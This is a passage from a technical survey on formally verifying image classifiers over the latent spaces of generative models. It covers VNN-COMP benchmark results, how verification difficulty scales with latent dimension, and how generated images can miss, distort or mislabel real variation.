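| With both | 94.7% | 94.9% | 0.0135 | 1.25 | 1.66 |

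Compared with ordinary training, training with pixel noise more than tripled the pixel distance but slightly reduced the latent distance. Latent distance ranks the classifiers in the same order as accuracy on generated faces. Buzhinsky and colleagues found that latent robustness was also associated with accuracy on ordinary photographs. It had no positive association with pixel robustness on faces and scenes, though the two rose together on digits. In a later version with fifteen classifiers per dataset, they again found the association with accuracy but called the evidence on the relationship between latent and pixel robustness inconclusive.

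Their tentative explanation is that accuracy measures failures on random natural images, while latent robustness measures how close such failures are. The last column supports this. On faces, each classifier reaches 74% to 76% of its limit, so accuracy accounts for nearly all the differences between them. The comparison is only approximate, because the search starts from a shrunken code and the accuracies average over two classes. On digits, the measured distances are even 21% to 34% above the limits calculated this way.

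The generators also cause some of the failures. At s = 0.5, about half of the smallest label-changing steps on CelebA produced faces with visible artifacts, and nobody labelled the altered images by hand. A latent robustness score is most informative when it differs from what accuracy alone would predict. On bedrooms and churches, the two classifiers trained with pixel noise reached 67% and 76% of their limits, compared with 58% to 65% for the others, so noise training may have helped there in a way that the raw latent distances don't show.

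## What current verifiers can prove about networks that contain a generator

Most results so far come from researchers testing their own verifier on their own networks. VNN-COMP, the annual competition for neural network verifiers, allows a fairer comparison because the organisers run every tool on the same problems, using cloud machines of equal cost. One of its benchmarks consists of an image generator followed by a second network that interprets the image.

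### A generated car at a known distance

Feiyang Cai, Ali Arjomandbigdeli and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University built the benchmark from conditional GANs, whose generators take a chosen value as well as random noise. In this benchmark, the generator takes the distance to a vehicle ahead and four noise values that control the surroundings, and produces an image like one from a car's camera. The discriminator then takes that image and outputs a score for how real it looks and an estimate of the distance.

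The composed network therefore has only five inputs, but between 500,000 and 68 million parameters. Some versions use convolutional layers and others use vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and calculate how much each patch should influence the others. The images are 32 × 32 or 64 × 64 pixels. The 2026 edition had eight networks and 21 problems, and the total time limit was six hours, or about 17 minutes per problem.

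Each problem lets the five inputs vary over small ranges, whose sizes the benchmark's description does not give. The estimated distance must stay within a slightly wider range with the same centre as the range of true distances. For example, if the true distance varies from 0.40 to 0.50, the estimate might have to stay between 0.38 and 0.52. An estimate of 0.52 for a car at 0.40 would then meet the requirement despite an error of 0.12, and a network that always returned 0.45 would also pass. A proof therefore shows that the estimate stays within the allowed range, but not that it changes with the true distance.

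A stricter property would require the estimate to be within 0.02 of the distance for every input. Version 1.0 of the competition's file format couldn't express a direct relation between inputs and outputs, but Ladner and colleagues report that version 2.0, released in 2026, supports more general arithmetic constraints.

The property also leaves out the realism score, so a proof may cover images that the discriminator would score as fake. Cai and his colleagues intended the benchmark to test generators, using the discriminator to evaluate their output. But the generator and discriminator were trained together and may share mistakes, as the decoder and detector in GenProve's moustache test could.

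### Fewer proofs in 2026

The results below come from *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* by Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) and from Ladner and colleagues (2026). Each entry lists the problems proved, refuted with a counterexample, and left undecided.

| Tool | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| α-β-CROWN | 9 / 12 / 0 | 8 / 12 / 1 |
| Vibecheck | – | 8 / 12 / 1 |
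| PyRAT | 9 / 12 / 0 | 8 / 11 / 2 |
| NeuralSAT | 9 / 12 / 0 | 4 / 12 / 5 |
| NNV | 5 / 11 / 5 | 0 / 11 / 10 |
| nnenum | 7 / 10 / 4 | 0 / 1 / 20 |
| CORA | – | 0 / 7 / 14 |
| n2v | – | 0 / 6 / 15 |
| SobolBox | 9 / 10 / 2 | 9 / 10 / 0, and 2 wrong |
| Agate | – | 0 / 0 / 3, and 18 wrong |

Three tools solved every problem in 2025, but none did so without errors in 2026. Of the tools that took part in both years, all but SobolBox proved fewer properties in 2026. The benchmark's name changed from cgan-2023 to cgan2026, but neither report explains the revision. Both reports list the same version of NeuralSAT's code, which suggests that a change in the problems or the set-up caused its drop from nine proofs to four. This is weak evidence, though, because the version number could have been copied from one report to the next.

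α-β-CROWN and PyRAT achieved strong results in 2025 using convex over-approximations, which had proved nothing about generated images in GenProve's 2020 experiments. Small input ranges and repeated splitting probably explain most of the difference. α-β-CROWN bounds the estimated distance above and below by linear functions of the five inputs. Because these functions refer to the inputs directly, they preserve much of the dependence between pixels. The tool also uses branch and bound to split the input ranges. Halving each range once gives 32 smaller boxes, and within each box the generated images vary more nearly linearly with the inputs.

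#### Checking the claimed proofs

The organisers check each counterexample by running the network on it, but they count a claimed proof as correct unless another tool finds a valid counterexample. One tool, SobolBox, samples inputs, searches for the largest and smallest outputs, and reports a proof if the values it finds meet the requirement. Its developer describes these proofs as unsound. SobolBox received credit for nine of them in 2026, one more than α-β-CROWN, but it also gave two wrong answers. One of the organisers' long-term goals is to require every tool to produce a proof that a separate program can check.

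NNV's five proofs in 2025 may include some that are only probabilistic, because one of the methods it can use gives only probabilistic guarantees and the published totals don't separate those from ordinary proofs.

#### Convolutional networks and transformers

The totals also combine convolutional networks and transformers, so they don't show which architecture caused the failures. Another benchmark, with two small vision transformers of 68,000 to 76,000 parameters, gives some indirect evidence. Each property to prove is that the predicted label stays the same when each pixel changes by at most 1/255. α-β-CROWN proved 125 of 200 properties in 2025 and 123 in 2026. The benchmark's designers made the transformers shallow and narrow to help the verifiers, but also removed problems that a simple method could prove.

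A tool called ACT received credit for proving all 200 problems. The benchmark's designers had excluded most of the problems that had easily found counterexamples, so false proofs would be hard to detect. On another benchmark, ACT gave wrong answers to seven problems for which other tools found counterexamples.

Size alone is a less likely explanation for the failures. In 2026, α-β-CROWN solved all 18 problems on VGGNet-16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters, twice as many as the largest conditional GAN in the competition. But those problems limited changes to pixels, and some changed only one pixel, so they are not directly comparable with problems that vary a whole scene.

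### From a distance to a class label

Verifying the discriminator, which estimates a distance, takes mostly the same calculation as verifying a classifier. In both cases, the verifier first has to carry its bounds through the generator. It then needs a lower and an upper bound on one output to prove that the distance stays within a range, or nine lower bounds on differences between scores to prove a label among ten classes.

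Success rates on the distance problems can't be used to predict success rates for classifiers, because the difficulty depends on the requirement being verified. The designer of a distance problem can make it easier by widening the permitted range. A label has no tolerance to adjust, but a classifier's scores can vary a great deal without changing the label.

The competition also has a benchmark that includes a classifier. Marabou's developers took this benchmark from Wu and colleagues' work on sheared MNIST digits. In 2025, α-β-CROWN, NeuralSAT and CORA solved all 72 problems, with 65 proofs and seven counterexamples. In 2026, six tools solved all 72, with 64 proofs and eight counterexamples. The average time limit was five minutes per problem, a quarter of what Wu and colleagues had allowed.

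Konstantin Kaulen's SuperSimple, a deliberately basic tool, also did well on these problems. It searches for a counterexample by following gradients, then tries to prove the property using linear bounds without splitting. It found all eight counterexamples and 53 of the 64 proofs, but has no entry in the conditional-GAN results. Verifying a small digit classifier over a small eight-dimensional latent region is now routine, but larger image generators still require more advanced methods.

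### An aircraft on a taxiway

In 2021, Katz and colleagues also placed a conditional GAN in front of their aircraft controller. The GAN's inputs are the aircraft's sideways distance from the taxiway's centre line, its heading error, and two latent variables for other changes in the scene. The composed network therefore calculates a steering command from the aircraft's position and heading.

This makes the input region easier to interpret than a radius in an ordinary latent space. A proof can cover all positions within a stated distance of the centre line and all headings within a stated angle, as long as the generator draws the position and heading it is given. The obstacle benchmark tests a similar assumption about distance. More than half of its problems had counterexamples, so either the generator sometimes drew the car at the wrong distance or the discriminator misjudged a correct image.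 The designers' choice of tolerance also affects that share, but a generator's numerical inputs evidently need checking before anyone treats them as measurements.

Arjomandbigdeli and Bak later built a competition benchmark from the taxiing network. They approximate the controller's command Y by linear functions of its inputs x, each on its own region, and ask whether the error stays within fixed limits:

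Ax + b + l ≤ Y ≤ Ax + b + u

Here A and b define the linear function, and l and u are the lower and upper error limits. The two latent variables range from −0.8 to 0.8. Because the older file format couldn't relate the output to the inputs, the benchmark adds a connection that copies the inputs to the end of the network, where another layer calculates the difference. The obstacle benchmark could use the same technique to require an accurate estimate at every distance.

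The taxiing network has only about 203,000 parameters and four inputs. Six tools solved all 60 problems in 2025, and nine did so in 2026, each with 59 proofs and one counterexample. SuperSimple proved only 14, so splitting matters even with four inputs.

### Sixteen, 32 and 64 latent coordinates

The generator problems in the competition vary at most eight numbers. Le, Duong and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying DNN-based Semantic Communication Against Generative Adversarial Noise*, tested larger latent spaces in a system that sends images by radio. An encoder compresses an image into a short vector for transmission, and a decoder at the receiving end turns the vector back into an image for a classifier. The vector is a latent code and the decoder is a generator. The latent dimension is the number of values in the vector, all of which radio interference can change.

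The interference comes partly from another generator, a small network trained to produce noise that causes classification errors but resembles ordinary radio noise. Its random input and its output both have the same length as the transmitted vector. Le and colleagues first calculate the lowest and highest value this network can produce in each coordinate, subject to a power limit. In the main proof, they replace the network with a box containing all of these values. The proof also covers ordinary radio noise within fixed limits and a range of blur in the original image.

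The box is an over-approximation, so if a search finds a counterexample in it, the program checks whether the noise generator can cause the same error.

Le and colleagues ran two verifiers on 300 properties for each latent dimension. The entries again give the numbers proved, refuted and undecided:

| Latent dimension | NeuralSAT | α-β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 150 / 105 / 45 | 98 / 107 / 95 |
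| 32 | 13 / 95 / 192 | 13 / 98 / 189 |
| 64 | 1 / 94 / 205 | 1 / 91 / 208 |

In the table, the number of counterexamples fell slightly as the dimension rose, and nearly all the lost proofs became undecided cases. These results don't support the paper's conclusion that shorter vectors make the system more secure and that systems with 64 coordinates are more vulnerable. The systems with 64 coordinates may be as robust as those with 16, or more so, but the verifiers couldn't prove this in the time allowed. The shorter vector is still the better choice for someone who needs a proof before using a system.

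In a second experiment, Le and colleagues varied the strength of the noise. When they raised the permitted noise level from −5 to 5 decibels relative to the signal, NeuralSAT's proofs fell from 81 to 35 out of 300, while its counterexamples rose from 66 to 125. Stronger noise caused many real errors, whereas more coordinates had mainly made the problems harder to decide.

One reason is that the number of boxes produced by splitting can double with each added latent dimension. Halving every coordinate once gives 65,536 boxes in 16 dimensions and about 18 billion billion in 64. Verifiers can split only some coordinates, or split on the signs of ReLU inputs instead, but each additional coordinate also loosens the bounds. Line segments avoid this growth because they have only one dimension to split.

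However, the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of dimension. The power limit applies to each coordinate separately, so the same limit allows a noise vector twice as long with 64 coordinates as with 16. The encoder and decoder also change with the dimension. A cleaner test would keep the 64-coordinate system and allow noise in only 16 of its coordinates, then in 32, with the same limit on the noise vector's total length.

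Despite these reservations, the result suggests that a network's size is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. The whole communication system has about 160,000 parameters, fewer than the taxiing network, yet more than two-thirds of its properties remained undecided at dimension 64. Hanspal and Lomuscio had similar trouble with their 32-coordinate boxes, even though they had removed the decoder from the proof.

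### Diffusion models

The generators in these experiments produce an image in a single pass. The benchmark descriptions in the 2025 and 2026 competition reports include no diffusion models, which would be harder to verify for two reasons. First, a diffusion model starts from random noise that usually has as many values as the image (12,288 for a 64 × 64 colour image) or as a compressed version of it. Second, it applies a denoising network repeatedly. With 50 steps, a verifier would have to propagate its bounds through that network 50 times before reaching the classifier, and any looseness in the bounds from one step would carry into the next.

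Restricting the starting noise to a line segment would solve the problem of input dimension but not the problem of network depth. A model that needs only one or a few steps would reduce the depth and might be a more realistic target for current tools.

Randomized smoothing over latent codes avoids both problems in principle. But a certificate based on 10,000 generated images, each taking 50 denoising steps, would require 500,000 runs of the denoising network. Like Wong and Kolter's certificates, it would also apply only to a majority vote.

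## Where a generator's output and the real variation come apart

A sound proof about generated images applies to photographs only if the generator imitates the real change well enough. The standard it must meet depends on the method, and the table compares the main methods.

| Method | Latent region | Generator | Object of the proof | Guarantee | Largest network | Assumption about the generator |
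|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenProve | Segment between two codes | VAE or CycleAE | Face attributes | Proof, or bounds on a fraction | About 99,000 neurons | Only the intended feature changes between the codes |
| GCert | Segment in one direction | GAN or CycleGAN | Labels, face matches, steering | Proof, or bounds on a fraction | Steering network for 256 × 128 images | The direction keeps its meaning along the whole segment |
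| Wong and Kolter | Ball | Conditional VAE | Smoothed classifier | Majority vote, with high confidence | No limit on size | Every real variant has a close match in the ball |
| Wu and colleagues | Small box | Conditional VAE ending in a sigmoid | Labels | Proof | Generator with 3,072 sigmoids, small classifier | The generator reaches the full strength of the change |
| Hanspal and Lomuscio | Segment, axis or box | None in the proof | Last layers of the classifier | Proof | ResNet-18 and MobileNetV2, last layers only | None, but the real variants' codes must lie in the region |
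| Fijalkow and Gupta | Balls around random codes | One GAN per class | Labels | Estimated share of balls | Digit classifiers | Each GAN draws only its own class |
| Abu Zaid and colleagues | Ball with a stated share of the distribution | Flow | Confidence of the answer | Proof | Classifier for 10 × 10 digits | The flow's distribution matches the real one |
| VNN-COMP | Box of five inputs | Conditional GAN | Estimated distance | Proof | 68 million parameters | The car appears at the distance given |

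*Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* calls an accurate specification of realistic conditions a key part of verification. The last column describes that part, which none of the verifiers checks.

Let V be the set of photographs a camera could record after the intended change, let S be the generated set, as before, and let t(v) be the label that careful people would give an image v. Ideally, S equals V, and t(v) is the required label y for every v in the set. A certificate is too weak if S leaves out images in V, too strong if S includes images that never occur, and wrong if it counts a mistake as correct behavior.

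### Missing variants

Some real variants may have no code in the region:

there is a v in V such that G(z) ≠ v for every z in Z

The certificate is then too weak. It remains true of the generated images, but the classifier may fail on v.

The two-pixel example from the discussion of GenProve shows how large the failure can be. The generated path runs from (0, 0) to (1, 0) and then to (1, 1), and the classifier's score never falls below 0.2 on it. Suppose that in reality both pixels brighten together, so the real images are (u, u) with u from 0 to 1. Their score is

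s(u, u) = 2|u − 0.5| − 0.3

This is negative when u lies between 0.35 and 0.65, so the classifier fails on 30% of the real path, although the certificate for the generated path still holds. The two paths have the same endpoints, so a user who encodes and decodes the two end photographs will find no reconstruction gap.

Extending the certificate with pixel balls around the generated path helps only partly. The label holds at every point less than 0.2 from the path, but the real images lie up to 0.5 from it. The extended certificate covers the 40% of real images nearest the two ends of the path and none of the failures.

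*HyperNet-Adaptation for Diffusion-Based Test Case Generation* (2026) provides some evidence, for photographs, that a latent search misses recognisable images. Its tool, HyNeA, looks for images that a classifier gets wrong. It attaches a small network to a diffusion model and trains that network afresh for each image, instead of moving a latent code. The resulting images may fall outside the set that the unmodified generator can produce, and a certificate for that generator would not cover any that do.

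Twenty people judged ImageNet pictures from HyNeA and from two tools that search the latent codes of fixed generators: Mimicry, which mixes StyleGAN codes, and GIFTbench, which recombines the codes of a diffusion model. They still saw the original class in 79% of HyNeA's pictures, 29% of Mimicry's and 46% of GIFTbench's. The comparison is rough because the tools used different generators and GIFTbench covered only two of the ten classes.

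### Unrealistic images

A latent region can also include codes whose images show nothing recognisable:

there is a z in Z such that no label fits G(z)

The certificate is too strong when S contains unrealistic images, because the classifier then has to give the label y even to a smudge. A failed proof may therefore be uninformative about the classifier. A successful proof is still valid for all the realistic images in S, but it doesn't show that the images in S are realistic. In the two-pixel example, the proof succeeds even though every generated image except the two ends is unrealistic.

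Riccio and Tonella (2022), in *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs*, measured how often this happens in software testing. They ran five programs that search for misclassified images, starting from a handwritten 5, a 5 on a house number (from the SVHN dataset), or an ImageNet pizza. Each program produced 100 images for each digit task, and four also produced 20 each for ImageNet. Two of 220 crowd workers looked at each image and either chose a class or answered that it showed none. An image counted as valid if both chose a class, and the percentages exclude images on which the two disagreed about validity.

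Two of the programs use generative models. Sinvad adds random noise to single latent coordinates, and Feature Perturbations changes the outputs of a generator's first layers. The "label kept" columns give the share of valid images that still showed the original class.

| Images | Sinvad, valid | Sinvad, label kept | Feature Perturbations, valid | Feature Perturbations, label kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
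| MNIST | 100% | 58% | 99% | 54% |
| House numbers | 90% | 9% | 81% | 46% |
| ImageNet | 60% | 83% | 100% | 100% |

Invalid images were rare for MNIST and more common for house numbers. The ImageNet figures are weak evidence because workers agreed on only 10 of Sinvad's 20 images.

Codes far from the centre of the latent space are a likely source of unrealistic images. In *Generating Latent Space-Aware Test Cases for Neural Networks using Gradient-Based Search* (2025), Speth, Jasper and colleagues searched the latent space of a conditional VAE for traffic signs that a classifier gets wrong. They drew starting codes within one standard deviation of the centre and let each coordinate move by at most 0.5. The classifier failed on 76% of the images produced by the search, compared with about 8% of those from random codes. The failure rate rose further when they drew the starting codes from a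 normal distribution, and they attribute this increase to the generator decoding distant codes into unrealistic images.

#### Realism at the expense of variety

StyleGAN users often avoid bad images by truncation, which pulls every code w towards the average code w̄:

w′ = w̄ + ψ(w − w̄), with ψ between 0 and 1

In *Latent Regularization in Generative Test Input Generation*, Merabishvili, Weißl and Stocco (2026) tested the effect of truncation on images close to a classifier's decision boundary. People judged 25 cases for each setting. On MNIST, they accepted 11 without truncation and 20 at ψ = 0.6, but the variety of the accepted images, measured by average perceptual distance (LPIPS), fell from 0.194 to 0.152. On clothing pictures, the same change raised the number accepted only from 23 to 24, while the distance fell from 0.240 to 0.166.

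Such small samples are noisy, and on MNIST the number accepted fell from 16 to 14 between ψ = 0.8 and ψ = 0.7 before rising again. Still, truncation removes unrealistic images by shrinking the generated set, so in principle it can also remove real variants. LPIPS can't detect this loss because it compares generated images with one another, not with photographs.

A verifier could handle truncation easily, since truncation only scales the latent region and moves it towards the average code w̄. But at ψ = 0.6, the starting photograph's code also moves 40% of the way to w̄, so the certified region would surround a more typical face than the one in the photograph.

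### Images whose true label changes

The most harmful difference arises when an image in the region clearly belongs to another class:

there is a z in Z such that t(G(z)) = c, where c ≠ y

If the proof succeeds, the classifier labels this image y, so the certificate guarantees a misclassification. If the proof fails because the classifier labels the image c, the classifier is right and the specification is wrong.

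Label changes were common in Riccio and Tonella's study. Although 90% of Sinvad's images looked like house numbers, only 9% of its valid house numbers still showed a 5. DLFuzz, which alters pixels directly, kept the label on 99% of its valid MNIST images and 50% of its valid house numbers. A search that moves through latent space until the classifier changes its answer will often reach an image that really belongs to another class, because a good classifier should change its answer there.

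Maryam, Biagiola and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation*, compared three kinds of generator within one search program. They started from 100 generated images per task and recruited 364 people, and again two people judged each image. For the larger of two step sizes, the entries show how many images were misclassified, how many both people found valid, and how many of those kept the original label.

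| Images | VAE | GAN | Diffusion model |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99 / 73 / 36 | 96 / 67 / 42 | 87 / 35 / 12 |
| House numbers | 66 / 26 / 8 | 83 / 30 / 15 | 95 / 22 / 4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 39 / 12 / 4 | 69 / 22 / 5 | 87 / 54 / 37 |
| ImageNet, teddy bear | 14 / 14 / 9 | 85 / 71 / 23 | 87 / 82 / 46 |
| ImageNet, pizza | 25 / 20 / 15 | 99 / 86 / 44 | 73 / 73 / 63 |

Adding up the table, only 363 of the 1,104 apparent failures, or 33%, were valid images with the original label. The diffusion model did best on photographs and worst on digits. (The paper's text credits it with up to 32 times as many preserved labels as the GAN on CIFAR-10, but the counts are 37 and 5.)

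Class labels from a conditional generator need checking because they may not match the images. The GANs received the intended class as an input, but 25 of the 67 valid MNIST digits they generated showed a different class. Speth and colleagues chose a conditional VAE partly because it supplies a label for every generated image, and Fijalkow and Gupta's definition also relies on a generator that fixes the class.

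*Targeted Deep Learning System Boundary Testing* (2024) introduced Mimicry and reports that people recognised the original class in 46% of the images it generated for MNIST and 19% of those for ImageNet. Mimicry is designed to find images between two classes, so low figures are partly expected. Still, a latent region that produces such images is a poor choice for a certificate that requires one label throughout.

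Riccio and Tonella, and Maryam and colleagues, selected their images because the classifier had changed its answer. Their percentages indicate how often a counterexample might be a false alarm, but not the share of bad images in a typical latent region. Mimicry's images can lie on either side of the decision boundary, so the classifier may still give some of them the original label. A certificate would be wrong if it covered images that the classifier still labels y but people see as another class, and Mimicry's percentages don't show how many of its images are like this.

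#### Measuring semantic drift

Recent testing tools stay close to the starting image to limit label changes. *Latent Anchor-Driven Test Generation for Deep Neural Networks* (Duan, Dwyer and Yang, 2026) introduced LATTE, which encodes an image and moves its code towards the code of an image from another class. LATTE divides the line between the two codes into ten equal steps and by default stops after three.

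They measure semantic drift with DINOv2, a vision model that turns each image into a list of features φ:

drift = 1 − φ(x)·φ(x′) / (‖φ(x)‖ ‖φ(x′)‖)

The drift is 0 if the two feature lists point in the same direction. The average drift was 0.112 on MNIST and 0.066 on ImageNet for LATTE, 0.135 and 0.093 for Sinvad, and 0.159 and 0.114 for Mimicry. After five parts instead of three, LATTE's drift reached about 0.29 on MNIST but stayed below 0.18 on ImageNet.

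LATTE's images are closer to their starting points on this scale, but that does not mean they keep their labels. Two short strokes can turn a 3 into an 8, and a new background can alter much of a photograph without changing its subject. Duan and colleagues count any changed prediction as a failure, though they acknowledge that it need not be an error. They did not ask people to label the images. Human labels would make it possible to estimate, for each dataset, how often images keep their class at a given drift.

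### A reconstructed starting image

The reconstruction gap can leave the starting photograph x outside the certified set:

G(E(x)) is in S, but x is not

The certificate is too weak even for the user's original photograph. If the reconstruction also shows a different class, the certificate is wrong at the centre of the input set.

Speth and colleagues trained their conditional VAE on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. Every reconstruction was so blurred that they could not test a classifier on that dataset. The loss of a detail that matters to only one class would be harder to notice than blur this severe.

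Testing tools often start from generated images, which avoids having to reconstruct a real one, but the generated image may not resemble a real one. In the experiments by Maryam and colleagues, the classifier recognised 99 of the VAE's 100 starting digits for MNIST but only 14 of its 100 teddy bears. It recognised 85 of the GAN's teddy bears and 87 of the diffusion model's.

A user who needs the original photograph in the set can add the missing difference back to every generated image:

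G′(z) = G(z) + x − G(E(x))

Adding the decoder's reconstruction error on x to every image it generates makes the output at z = E(x) exactly x. A verifier can handle this correction easily because it is constant. The correction works best for small changes or changes of brightness. It can make other images in the region less realistic because it stays in place when the content moves. If the head turns, for example, a fine wrinkle that the decoder left out would remain at its old position while the face moved.

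### Filtering by a model of the data

One remedy for unrealistic images is to check only the images that a model of the data distribution accepts. *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems* (2023) describes a method of this kind, distribution-based falsification and verification (DFV), which directs both the search for errors and the proof towards meaningful regions of the input space. With a score q for how typical an image is and a threshold τ, such a property could take the form

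f(G(z)) = y for every z in Z with q(G(z)) ≥ τ

The verifier must also analyze the network that computes q, but it can then ignore any counterexample that q rejects. However, a filter only removes images from S, so it can't add missing variants. In the diagonal example, a perfect filter would leave just the two ends of the generated path. The proof would succeed on those two images, but the classifier would still fail on 30% of the real ones.

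Riccio and Tonella's data show that practical filters are far from perfect. They tested two filters, DAIV and SelfOracle, each built on a VAE trained on the classifier's training data. Both rely on the VAE reconstructing unfamiliar images badly. SelfOracle fits a gamma distribution to the reconstruction errors on the training data and rejects images whose error is unusually large.

Averaged over all five programs, the filters agreed with people 78% of the time, but both filters accepted all 26 images from Sinvad and Feature Perturbations that people judged invalid. This failure matters for latent-space verification. It probably happens because a generator trained on the same data produces images with familiar local features, which a VAE reconstructs well even when the whole picture makes no sense. A filter that used the same autoencoder as the generator would probably be even worse at detecting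 such images.

The filters also rejected readable images. DAIV rejected 59 of the 99 DLFuzz digits that both people could read, and both filters rejected all 46 readable house numbers from DeepJanus, a program that redraws digits as black-and-white outlines. A filter meant to remove unrealistic images can therefore leave valid variants out of the input set.

*Test Input Validation for Vision-based DL Systems* (2025) checks whether test images are valid by combining several measures of image similarity with human labels for selected examples. It reports an average accuracy at least 12.9% higher than earlier methods. That would reduce the manual work in testing, but a proof has to cover every latent code in the region, including the few that the method misjudges.

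Abu Zaid and colleagues need no separate filter with a flow, because they can choose a latent region that contains a known share of the flow's distribution. They also check whether the classifier is overconfident in the far tail of that distribution, a check that makes sense even for images that belong to no class. Both checks still depend on the flow, which may assign a low probability to a real variant that was rare in its training data.

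### Measuring coverage with held-out variants

A user can find what a generator leaves out only by comparing its output with real variants. The user holds some variants out of the generator's training data and searches the latent region for the closest match to each, as Wong and Kolter did. An exact match is unlikely, so the user sets a distance δ within which an output counts as a match. If 300 randomly chosen variants all have a match within δ, the user can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of variants from the same source lack one.

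The 1% could include every case that matters, such as all photographs taken at dusk. The result also does not cover variants from another source, and a close match alone does not provide a guarantee for the real image.

The user could instead run the classifier directly on the 300 variants. If it labels them all correctly, the user gets the same 95% confidence that it fails on fewer than 1% of such variants, without a generator or a verifier. In the diagonal example, testing the classifier on ten real images would reveal its weakness 97% of the time.

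Coverage tests are more useful when the classifier's failures are rare. If the 0.3 in the classifier's score were replaced with 0.002, the classifier would fail on only 0.2% of the diagonal, and ten real images would reveal a failure 2% of the time. But 80% of the real images are more than 0.1 from the generated path, so the same ten would almost certainly show that the generator misses most of the variation. The user would then know not to rely on the certificate, even without finding an error. The result would also apply to any other classifier tested with that generator.

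### Asking people

People can judge whether generated images are realistic and correctly labeled, which a coverage test does not measure. If they accept all 300 images generated from randomly drawn codes, we can be 95% confident that at most 1% of images drawn this way are bad. The label could still change in a small part of the region. People who see only generated images also can't be expected to notice a variant that is missing from them.

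Human raters disagree about generated images. In Riccio and Tonella's study, pairs of workers agreed on the validity of only 68% to 76% of house numbers, depending on the program. In the HyNeA survey, agreement between raters was 0.336 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Some generated images have no settled true label, so it is unclear what a proof or counterexample involving them means.

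The HyNeA paper proposes FID as an automatic substitute for ratings of realism, and the two had a rank correlation of 0.82 across training settings. This supports using FID to choose a setting, but a collection with a good FID can still contain unrealistic images from a particular latent region.

People can inspect a few images on a segment and extend their judgement to the infinitely many others. They could inspect the images at 21 evenly spaced codes, and ExactLine could find every point between those codes where a piecewise linear generator bends. A program could then calculate the largest difference between any image on the segment and the nearest inspected one. If that difference is too small for anyone to see, their verdict on the inspected images applies to the whole segment. The same spacing in a box with eight latent coordinates would require about 38 billion images, so people could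 check only a sample of them.
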